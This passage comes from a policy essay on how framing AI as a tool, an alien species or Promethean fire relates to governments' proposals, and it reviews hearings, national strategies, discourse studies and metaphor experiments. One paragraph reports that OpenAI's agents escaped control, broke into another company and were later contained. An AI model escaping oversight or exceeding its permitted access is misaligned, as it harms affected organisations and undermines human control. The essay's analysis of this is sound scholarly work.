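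Calling AI a helpful tool did not settle what the government should do. The fourth witness, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, wanted federal support for regional AI clusters and complained that the United States had missed its 2019 goal of doubling AI research funding. PALTmed (2026), an association for doctors in long-term care, noted that witnesses also emphasised strong oversight. Two days later, senators from both parties questioned a health official about AI in patients' records, as Bloomberg Government's *Senators Press HHS Tech Official on AI Use in Health Records* (2026) reports. The literal claim that AI can help radiologists and factories is compatible with both federal support and strict oversight, since governments closely regulate X-ray machines, which also help radiologists.

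Testifying to US senators in May 2023, Sam Altman described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature" and suggested a licensing agency for the most powerful models. By May 2025, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), he was saying that it would be "disastrous" to require approval before release. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, attributes part of the change to the new administration's more optimistic approach. Altman was already calling AI a tool when he suggested licensing, so that description cannot explain why he changed his position.

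### A British national champion

Keir Starmer's government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it, describes AI mainly as a source of economic growth and better public services. Ministers accepted all 50 of his recommendations, including zones for faster data centre construction and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for research by 2030. They also promised that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation, but this metaphor, which comes from heroin use, had no visible effect on the policy.

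Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions among the leading companies. He recommended a government unit, UK Sovereign AI, to work with private firms and increase the country's stake in the most advanced systems. The plan describes AI in businesslike terms and offers state support to favoured firms, without using metaphors of stolen fire or a Manhattan Project.

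A literal version contains two claims. The first is that Britain will be richer if people use AI more, and the second is that it will be richer still, or safer, if British companies make the AI. The first claim supports much of the plan but not the creation of national champions, because a hospital can save time with American software. The second needs evidence that a government can create such a company and keep it in the country.

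Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is not an encouraging precedent for Clifford's plan. About a year before the plan, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that Britain already had a "national champion" in DeepMind, but that an American company owned it. Excluding DeepMind reduced Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2% to 1.9%. The country had only 1.4% of the world's computing capacity, and DeepMind had given access to computing power as one reason for selling. Clifford's increase in public computing might help with that, although a successful start-up could still sell itself to the highest bidder.

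AI Now's main complaint was that ministers had never explained what a domestic AI industry was for. They wanted Britain to be an "AI superpower" and measured success by rankings, while AI adoption by British businesses remained uneven. Clifford answers part of this criticism by paying much attention to public services and adoption, but he doesn't fully answer the rest, since "maker, not taker" still treats ownership of advanced AI as a goal in itself.

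Ian Hogarth also linked an economic account of AI to national champions, five years before he warned of godlike AI. In a 2018 essay quoted by AI Now, he called AI an "omni-use technology" that would affect every part of society, and asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google. His later plan for the Island also put governments in charge, so he favoured or at least considered public ownership both when he described AI in economic terms and when he described it as godlike.

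### School bans on a use of AI

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reported that New York City announced a ban covering elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. These bans restrict who uses AI and where, like a rule against calculators in an examination. They do not stop anyone from developing a model or adults from using one.

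The argument for banning AI in class is that children may learn less if a machine does their work. It doesn't depend on seeing AI as an alien mind or a godlike power. However, the evidence supports a narrower rule better than a complete ban. A Stanford review described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A district might reasonably wait for better studies before allowing AI in class, but the ban would be harder to defend if those studies showed that explanations and practice help.

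People who accept Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can support these restrictions. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes or lost jobs. The writer in Prospect was "deeply sympathetic" to the thesis but worried by the word "normal". Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, urged her audience to reject the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk for a series on AI in education. A teacher could hear "normal" as a reason to accept AI in the classroom, even though schools forbid many normal things.

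### Responsibility for tools that act alone

Calling AI a tool keeps attention on the people who made it and switched it on, who can answer for what it does. If an agent "goes rogue", the company that built it can look like another victim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the most important harms, such as mass surveillance and growing inequality, to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends, and describing AI as a new species can draw attention away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the organisations that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents, so the tool frame doesn't have to put all the blame on the user.

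The word "tool" fits less well when an AI system decides what to do next. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes agents as AI tools "empowered to take action on their own" that might replace human actors. Ordinary tools, such as hammers, don't replace the people who use them. Jackson recommends resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but as part of a national strategy for competing in AI.

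Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that somebody who leaves an agent to work for hours may not know what it is doing. They argue that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit disappears, and the person may end up approving actions without checking them. They therefore rely on audits, monitoring and automatic limits, and their case depends on how well those work.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July, which the company was slow to discover, is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They had argued that dangerous behaviour would appear first in less important settings, and in a sense it did, because nobody had yet trusted these agents with anything important. But their argument also depends on those settings staying unimportant, and the agents broke into another company from theirs. Hugging Face's success in containing them is better evidence for resilience, because it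 came from defences outside the laboratory.

Calling AI a "tool", like calling it a "species", can lead readers to assume an answer to the dispute about control before they look at the evidence. The phrase "can and should remain in control" combines a forecast with a recommendation, and people may not follow the recommendation. Legislators can assign responsibility without settling the dispute, as Hawley and Murphy tried to do with their bill on hacking by AI agents. Such a law would give companies a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it would prevent break-ins only if the companies could tell in time what the agents were doing.

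## What discourse studies show about frames and proposals

Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a tool and recommended resilience. NSCAI had also called it a tool, but wanted a state-backed race with China. So a frame doesn't dictate a policy, though it might still make some policies more likely. Testing this requires reading many documents in a consistent way. Researchers have done so with national strategies, parliamentary papers, Senate hearings and millions of tweets, but most were trying to answer other questions.

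### Similar language, different policies

In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues examined 49 AI policy documents published in the EU and the United States between 2016 and 2018. The writers ranged from the House of Lords to the consultancy Accenture. Six people coded the passages about what the state and the public should do. They found a common argument that a few large technology companies dominate AI, so society's needs get too little attention, and that the remedy is a more active state and wider public participation. The documents often call for the state to both promote AI and guard against its dangers. One British parliamentary group wanted the government to "harness the opportunities and protect society from the risks".

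The problem and the remedy clearly belong together in this story, but partly by definition. Ulnicane and colleagues took their idea of a frame from Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who described it as a story about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed", so a frame of this kind always includes a remedy. Ulnicane's team also looked mainly for what the documents had in common, and they do not report whether the writers who complained most about big companies also asked for the most state action. Their study is good evidence that experts and officials shared a way of talking about government's role, but they leave what governments then did to later research. They do give one discouraging example, a European Commission expert group that was supposed to represent many interests but had 52 seats dominated by industry.

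A single document can also give AI more than one purpose, and a minister could use any of them to defend the same research grant. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, found that AI policy documents present the technology both as a source of economic growth and as an answer to problems such as climate change, without discussing whether these aims are compatible.

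In 2022, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), they found that all four governments describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, and conclude that it calls for political leadership. The governments' policies then diverge for cultural, political and economic reasons. The shared description cannot explain these differences, though it may help explain why all four governments wanted a strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that such promises lock governments in, because money spent on AI has to produce a return. This is plausible, but lock-in takes years, and the four strategies can only show what governments promised at the start.

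In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 1,068 pages from 22 strategies that governments in 21 European countries published between September 2017 and February 2020. One of the researchers also spent six months observing three committees that were drafting strategies. They were first interested in how the strategies set a direction for policy, but noticed how often hope and fear appeared side by side and built their coding around that.

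Bucher and colleagues argue that national AI strategies create urgency by showing readers a good future and a bad one and telling them that the choice cannot wait. Belgium's strategy says that "we live in exciting times" and soon afterwards that the country is at risk of falling behind. Finland's warns of large-scale unemployment, while Germany's says that drivers will soon no longer have to hunt for parking spaces. Other passages calm readers by comparing AI with familiar things such as the steam engine, or appeal to national pride, as when the Czech strategy points out that a Czech writer coined the word "robot".

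To check their reading, they used VADER, a program that scores sentences as positive, negative or neutral from a list of words. Most sentences scored neutral or positive, with a smaller share of negative ones in most of the documents. Iceland's warnings come near the beginning, Germany's emotional language comes later, and Austria's document is gloomy throughout. These scores are a rough guide at best. A word list may well count "intelligence" as a positive word, for instance, which would raise the score of every sentence about artificial intelligence.

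Bucher and colleagues state that they do not trace effects on behaviour and cannot measure what readers felt. Their results are also little help in predicting policy, because nearly every strategy pairs hope with fear, so the pairing cannot explain why governments chose different measures. Austria's tone is gloomier than Germany's and might go with more cautious rules, but they did not compare tone with measures. An adviser told them that in one country "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric". If so, the language there came from someone who could also shape the policy directly.

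All 22 strategies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the release apparently did not change how politicians in the European Parliament talk about AI. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works, reports that the narratives stayed largely the same. Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that politicians can govern AI and called for coordinated regulation.

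The AI Act changed a good deal between the Commission's 2021 draft and the law the EU adopted in 2024, which added separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release is a much better explanation for this than a set of narratives that barely changed.

### From a vision of AI to a demand

Senators and witnesses in Washington have linked descriptions of AI to policy more openly. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach, who coded the testimony alone in passages of about three lines, found three recurring ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies that build it are serving American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses used these ideas to support light rules and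 that senators adopted the ideas.

William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Like the demon in Sanders's bill, a genie is a powerful supernatural being, but Dally's point was that limits on AI would not work. Writers who want a ban stress that people could still stop the summoning, while those who oppose limits stress that the creature has already escaped.

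Senator Cory Booker also used the genie metaphor, and Leach presents this as an example of a senator sharing the industry's assumptions. But Booker used it in the first hearing and Dally in the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry or used a common expression. The order fits industry influence better for the claim that AI will help cure cancer, which Sam Altman made in the first hearing and Senator Richard Blumenthal repeated in the second, although that idea was also common outside the Senate.

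The three ideas did not reliably lead to light rules, either. Someone who believes AI is unstoppable can reject a pause and still support strict regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and he had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause and compared the AI boom to a gold rush without enough law enforcers. Two months later, he and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to register their most advanced models with an independent oversight body. Altman had suggested a licensing agency in the first hearing.

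Leach did not count how often speakers who used one of these ideas went on to oppose regulation, but the quotations show that some witnesses used inevitability and patriotism to argue against strong rules. The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so it is unclear exactly how far industry outnumbered everyone else.

Oldenburg and Papyshev connect three visions of AI with three sets of demands. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* to represent people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto to represent those who want to speed up AI development, and a statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent scholars who focus on present harms. They asked the same questions of each text, including what future it describes, who wins and loses, and how much people can still change. MIRI wants an off switch, Andreessen wants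 the state not to interfere, and DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to have a say in research and a right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy.

This is a useful close reading, but with only one text for each vision, it cannot show that the vision predicts the demand. The author, the vision and the demand all change together from one text to the next. A different text might have changed the result. If Brad Sherman's office had represented the fear of a new species, for example, the matching demand would have been research grants and monitoring. Oldenburg and Papyshev also deliberately chose manifestos, which people write to connect a vision with a demand, so an ordinary regulation would have been a harder test.

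DAIR's text is a partial counterexample to the idea that calling AI a tool leads to light rules. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's account, DAIR holds that a technology's effects depend on who uses it and how, which is close to the tool frame. Yet DAIR also defends refusing to build a harmful system even when engineers could build it.

They also argue that visions like these are becoming policy, citing the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as one example. But they say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

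### Tool or agent, slower or faster

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) describe three debates, over how to build AI, whether it is more like a tool or a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. They treat the last two as separate, though these would be a single debate if calling AI a tool made people want to speed up and seeing it as a mind made them want to slow down. They conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets.

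The interviews include several combinations of views. A participant called Sergio insisted that AI is "still a tool" and said he stops listening when anyone uses a word like "catastrophic". Deepak decided to have humanlike conversations only with humans, but he worried that a few companies could gain the kind of power Britain once had over India's textile industry. Richard thought the most ethical thing people could do was to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence", and saw no reason to keep discussing the ethics. He apparently expected AI to have a mind and welcomed it. MIRI's researchers also expect an AI with goals of its own, but want to prevent it.

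These examples show that people can agree in one dispute and disagree in the other, but not how often this happens. Anthis and colleagues did not check whether participants who saw AI as an agent were more likely to want a slowdown. They spoke to 44 people across the two years, counting once the 13 who took part in both, and only a strong connection would be noticeable in a group that small.

Anthis and colleagues also explain how a warning might have the opposite effect to the one its author wants. If someone says that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation, investors may remember only that it is coming. Altman wrote on social media in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". If Altman meant this seriously, Yudkowsky, who gave the alien metaphor its best-known form, helped to inspire a company whose central project he wants to stop.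 Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what frames cause, and one executive's remark is weak evidence. Still, the possibility is a good reason to keep an author's proposal separate from the frame's effect on readers.

### Which came first

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted messages week by week from 2017 to 2019 to examine whether politicians follow the public's way of talking or the reverse. A set of documents from a single period cannot show this. The data were 4.9 million public tweets with an AI hashtag, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to find frames of innovation, ethics and competition with other countries. One message could contain all three.

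The main model estimates how closely one group's messages follow another's in the same week. For the public and Congress, it looks like this:

Cₜ = a + bPₜ + eₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of congressional tweets in week *t*, Pₜ is the number of public tweets, and *b* measures how strongly they move together. The error term, eₜ, allows for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last.

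| Frame | Extra congressional tweets when public tweeting rises by one standard deviation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13.1% | No |
| Competition | 3.7% | No |

Congress seemed to have little influence on the public, since the corresponding increase in public tweets was only 2.4%. A second model, which looked at the effects of earlier weeks, produced a similar pattern. Schiff concludes that the public can draw Congress's attention to AI, but has no special influence when it raises ethical concerns.

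Ethics still rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half of them in three years, while among the public it rose from 5 or 6% to about 8%. Members of Congress were probably getting the idea from others, such as researchers and campaigners. The public may also have had a modest influence on Congress's interest in ethics, but this would be hard to detect because members sent only 413 such tweets in three years.

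Schiff measured only attention, which is the main limitation in using the study to link frames to proposals. Someone tweeting about ethics might support a ban, ask for a study or recommend nothing. Schiff expects people who use the ethics frame to favour stricter rules and people who use the innovation frame to favour training and research funding, but did not test either expectation. Schiff also warns that an outside event could have made the public and Congress start tweeting at the same time.

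The keyword method also works better for short texts than for long ones, because a single keyword is enough to assign a frame. About 90% of the *New York Times* articles therefore count as using the innovation frame. The three frames are topics rather than metaphors, so a tweet that called AI a demon would count as using the ethics frame only if it also contained an ethics keyword.

### Sixteen documents compared

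None of these researchers matched frames with proposals document by document, but the policy documents from the earlier sections allow a rough attempt. If frames predicted proposals, alien, godlike and loss-of-control language would appear with bans or strict limits, and the Promethean frame with races and national champions. The product frame would appear with testing and liability, and the tool frame with light regulation.

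| Document | Frame | Who holds or should hold the power | Feared outcome | Proposal | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's *The Problem* | Alien, godlike | The AI | Extinction | Worldwide ban | Yes |
| ControlAI's British campaign | Alien, loss of control | The AI; Britain, for weaker systems | Extinction; dependence on foreign AI | International ban; investment in British AI | Partly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | The AI; for now, "AI oligarchs" | Nobody can control AI | Permanent ban and a pause | Yes |
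| Sherman's AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Alien | The AI | People go the way of the Neanderthals | Research and monitoring | No |
| Sunak's 2023 speech | Loss of control | The AI, in extreme cases | People lose control completely | Testing, with no rush to regulate | No |
| Gladstone report | Weapon, loss of control | Whoever has it, including thieves | Mass deaths | Licences and a ceiling on training | Partly |
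| CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* | Promethean | The United States | China catches up | Extend the American lead | Yes |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Promethean | The United States | China gets there first | A new Manhattan Project | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Promethean | No country alone | One country dominates, or loses control | Deterrence, chip controls and some competition | Partly |
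| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Promethean | Humanity | Technology guides people | Regulate firmly and slow down | No |
| NSCAI | Tool | The United States and its allies | China wins | A state-backed race | No |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | Tool | Britain | Britain only buys AI from others | National champions | No |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Tool | People and institutions | Misuse, accidents and inequality | Resilience and some regulation | Partly |
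| America's AI Action Plan | Tool, Promethean | The United States | Slow adoption; a lost race | Fewer rules and faster adoption | Yes |
| AI Act | Product, tool | Makers and users | Harm to safety and rights | Safety checks and nine bans | Partly |
| AI LEAD Act | Product | Makers | Injured users | Liability | Yes |

Six of the documents match the prediction, five partly match it, and five do not. The AI LEAD Act's match is weak evidence for the prediction, because its sponsors called AI a product in order to create product liability.

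The documents' proposals match the column on power somewhat more closely than they match the frames. All five documents that would give the power to one country or its allies favour strengthening that country's position, whether they call AI stolen fire or a tool. This is hardly surprising, because "America should hold this power" is already very close to "America should win the race". Of the five documents that put power mainly in the hands of the AI itself, three propose a ban, one proposes research and one proposes testing.

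The tally cannot be used to estimate how often frames match proposals. Suppose that 100 documents use the alien frame, another 100 use the tool frame, and 20 in each group call for a ban. In that case, the frame does not predict whether a document calls for a ban. Someone who wanted clear examples could still pick eight alien documents that call for a ban and eight tool documents that do not, and would find a perfect correlation. Someone who wanted surprising examples could pick the opposite and find a perfect correlation in the other direction, even though both people used real documents and described them accurately.

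The 16 documents include both obvious examples, such as MIRI's essay arguing for a ban, and exceptions, such as Sherman's bill, which is interesting largely because it breaks the pattern. Anyone who fills in the frame column also knows what each document proposes, which can influence close decisions. For instance, Sanders called superintelligent machines "products", so a different reader might have put his bill under the product frame and marked it as a mismatch.

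### A better test

A fair test would start with a list of documents compiled for another purpose. AGORA, the database of AI laws, is a good candidate. Researchers could draw documents from it at random within each country and year. They would also need a list of essays and reports from think tanks and campaign groups, where alien and godlike descriptions seem to be more common than in legislation.

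Documents that propose bans are probably rare in any such list. If they make up 2% of it, a random sample of 500 would contain about ten, too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers could include every document they find that proposes a ban and one in twenty of the other documents, then count each of those others twenty times in the analysis.

One team of coders would read only the descriptions of AI, with the recommendations and the authors' names removed. They would record whether the AI has aims of its own, who holds the power, and whether the passage is literal. Their categories would be made for AI, rather than Stone's general ones. A second team would read only the recommendations. They should record each rule separately, since one law can contain several kinds, as does the AI Act, which Ye and Li studied. At least two people on each team would code the same passages, so that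 the researchers could calculate kappa.

The researchers could then estimate the odds of a ban with a standard regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × alien + country + year + type of author + sponsor

Here *p* is the probability that a document proposes a ban, and "alien" is 1 if the document uses the alien frame and 0 if it doesn't. If *b* is clearly greater than zero, the frame helps predict a ban even among documents from similar places, times and authors. A stricter check would be to fit the model to half the documents and see whether including the frame improves its predictions for the other half.

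The controls for country, date, type of document and sponsor each deal with a particular problem. American documents may mention China more often and also favour competition. Documents from after ChatGPT may contain more frightening images and propose more regulation, with no direct connection between the two. A campaign group's essay can demand things that a government department never would. The same senator may introduce several bills with nearly identical wording, which should not count as independent evidence. Comparing bills by one sponsor, such as Hawley's two on liability, is also informative.

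Studying responses to a public consultation would make some of these controls unnecessary, because everyone responds to the same proposal at about the same time. Bakiner's 2023 study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act comes close to doing this. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that Bakiner found that different groups described AI differently and disagreed about how far the law should go. The type of group could explain both differences, so a researcher would have to compare companies with companies and charities with charities.

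The authors' beliefs are the hardest thing to control for, because if a belief led them both to use the images and to call for a ban, its effect would appear in the regression as an effect of the images. A third team of coders could record the literal claims in each document, such as how likely its authors think extinction is and whether they expect tests to reveal the danger in time. The researchers could then compare documents that make the same literal claims with and without the alien frame. If both groups called for bans equally often, the frame would not help predict bans.

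## What experiments show about metaphors and policy preferences

Even in a careful comparison of documents, an author's beliefs may explain both the metaphors and the proposals. Experiments avoid this problem, at least for readers, by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions. The groups should start with similar beliefs, so any large difference in the policies they prefer afterwards probably comes from the description. The best-known experiment of this kind is about crime rather than AI.

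### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. The crime statistics were identical. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Among the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Only 56% of those who read about a virus did so, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, 3% of the students pointed to the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics.

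In a second experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, "beast" or "virus", and 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group favoured enforcement. Many people had asked only for more police, so the researchers asked them in a follow-up question whether they wanted officers to catch criminals or to prevent crime. After this correction, the figures were 59% and 37%. Maas pointed out that most people wanted law and order whichever metaphor they read. That is true of the first count, but after the correction only the beast group had a majority for enforcement.

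Thibodeau and Boroditsky also tested how the metaphor works. In one experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. Which word they had been given made no difference to their proposals. In another experiment, people chose which part of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor influences people by shaping how they interpret what they read next.

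Thibodeau and Boroditsky also used the report without either word as a baseline. After the same correction, about half of its readers favoured enforcement, which is between the figures for "beast" and "virus", so the researchers concluded that both metaphors had an effect. But the baseline came from a separate experiment, and its readers had just been thinking of synonyms for one of the two words. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tested both metaphors and a version that began "Crime is a problem" within the same experiment. They also removed the report's other metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems", for half the participants. They found no effect of "beast" or "virus" in four experiments, one of them in Dutch. The largest had 1,026 participants, whose preferences they scored from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement. The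 averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

Two of the experiments measured opinions before and after people read the crime report, and people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues think that reading about crime has this effect by itself. But they asked about a country's top ten cities beforehand and about one city with soaring crime afterwards, so part of the shift may come from the change of question.

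Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had changed. Both teams had counted the option combining "neighborhood watch programs" and community outreach as enforcement. In an earlier survey, 35 people rated this option 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but in 2014, 242 other people rated it 37 on average. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, people in Steen's largest experiment who had read about a beast were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement.

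This result is fragile. Under the old coding, the virus group had appeared to favor enforcement more than the beast group in the combined data from the two laboratories. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran a new experiment that left out the disputed option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Cohen's *w*, which measures the strength of such a difference, was 0.09, and researchers usually call 0.1 small.

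The metaphor appears to have a small effect, which an experiment can easily miss. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made more difference than party affiliation. But in the new experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a difference almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply reported how people rated "problem" and "beast" for severity and other qualities. They concluded that replacing a metaphor with a supposedly neutral word also changes how vivid and alarming a text is. Replacing "summoning the demon" with a literal sentence may therefore make a proposal less persuasive just by making it duller.

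### Metaphors in political messages generally

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphorical frames were more persuasive than non-metaphorical ones. Some used metaphorical words, such as "under fire" and "casualties" to describe the euro crisis. Others used metaphorical concepts. For example, election news can treat politics as a game by focusing on who is ahead, even if the journalist never writes "race". Frames based on concepts had larger effects than those based on words.

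But these frames often change the information readers get as well as the image. For example, readers of an election story about who is winning learn about the polls, while readers of a different story may learn about tax plans. The larger effect may come from that difference in information.

Experiments may also understate the effects of strong language. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a 2017 review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors discourse analysts study are typically more negative and extreme than those used in experiments. For example, describing crime as a "virus" is milder than describing AI as a summoned demon.

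### Progress, Pandora and the Terminator

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment on the two frames that Nisbet and Scheufele call social progress and Pandora's box. The participants were 1,936 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, a fourth read neither, and no group saw the words "Pandora's box".

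Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". The researchers reversed the scores for the question about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable to AI.

| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both statements | 2.55 |
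| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the progress and Pandora groups was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about progress would be more favourable about 55% of the time. Because the researchers combined the three questions, the result doesn't show whether the warning made people want a ban or only made them less keen on paying for research.

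These very different forecasts changed people's views strikingly little. Even the group that had just read that AI could end humanity was, on average, still on the favourable side of the scale. But the message was only one sentence long, and Bingaman and colleagues suggest that repeated or longer messages might have a larger effect.

They also showed some participants pictures of an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo, some a pair of friendly robots, and others the Terminator and Ultron, a murderous AI from the Avengers films. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but frightening ones may strengthen a frightening claim. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Amazon speaker and the Siri logo with the statement about progress.

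### An AI with goals of its own

MIRI's researchers and others who use the alien frame describe an AI that pursues its own aims. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested reactions to a similar AI in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion can switch itself on and choose its own goals, and one day it abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other version, it does nothing until somebody turns it on. The researchers also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning it could sense and feel.

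Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported three bans on advanced AI, including one on developing AI-enhanced humans.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | None | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Higher, by 0.30 standard deviations |
| 3 | 741 | None | Slightly lower |
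| 4 | 1,451 | None | None |

In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised people's rating of its autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100. It also made them think AI somewhat more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations in that experiment and by less in the largest one. But it never made them more likely to support the bans.

This is odd at first, because people who thought AI more harmful were also much more likely to support bans. The correlation in the largest experiment was 0.58. One possibility is that fear doesn't cause support for bans, and that something else, such as a general distrust of technology, produces both. A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. Autonomy raised perceived harm by about 0.11 standard deviations in the largest experiment. Even if the whole correlation came from fear causing support for bans, support would rise by only 0.11 × 0.58,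 or about 0.06. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.06 would take about 4,400 people per group, and Pauketat and colleagues had about 725. Their experiments are good evidence against a large effect of autonomy on support for bans, but not against a very small one.

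The results for sentience are harder to interpret because they differed between experiments. The researchers suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may have changed how people react, or that people found it confusing to read about sentience and autonomy as separate things.

Autonomy and sentience also made people more inclined to think that AI deserves respect and fair treatment. In the largest experiment, autonomy increased this concern for AI more than it increased fear of it. Someone who accepts that AI is a new species may therefore want to protect it, which is very different from wanting MIRI's ban. The story probably encouraged sympathy, though, since every participant also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Corion, an overworked assistant that likes reading about the weather, also has little in common with Yudkowsky's hostile alien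 civilisation.

### Whom people blame

Some critics worry that calling an AI "rogue" lets the company behind it escape blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), researchers at the University of South Carolina tested a milder version of this idea with 122 students. The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice about treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, a company created the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot.

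The students rated the responsibility of the chatbot, the company and the patients separately, on a scale from 1 to 100. The chatbot averaged 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version, while the company averaged 72 and 69. Both groups held the company more responsible than the chatbot, and the wording made almost no difference to the averages.

The researchers found an effect only when they accounted for the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when they read the agent version, but those with more experience did not. The researchers also report that the agent wording reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company. This finding depends heavily on their statistical model, because the company's simple average rating for responsibility was slightly higher in that version.

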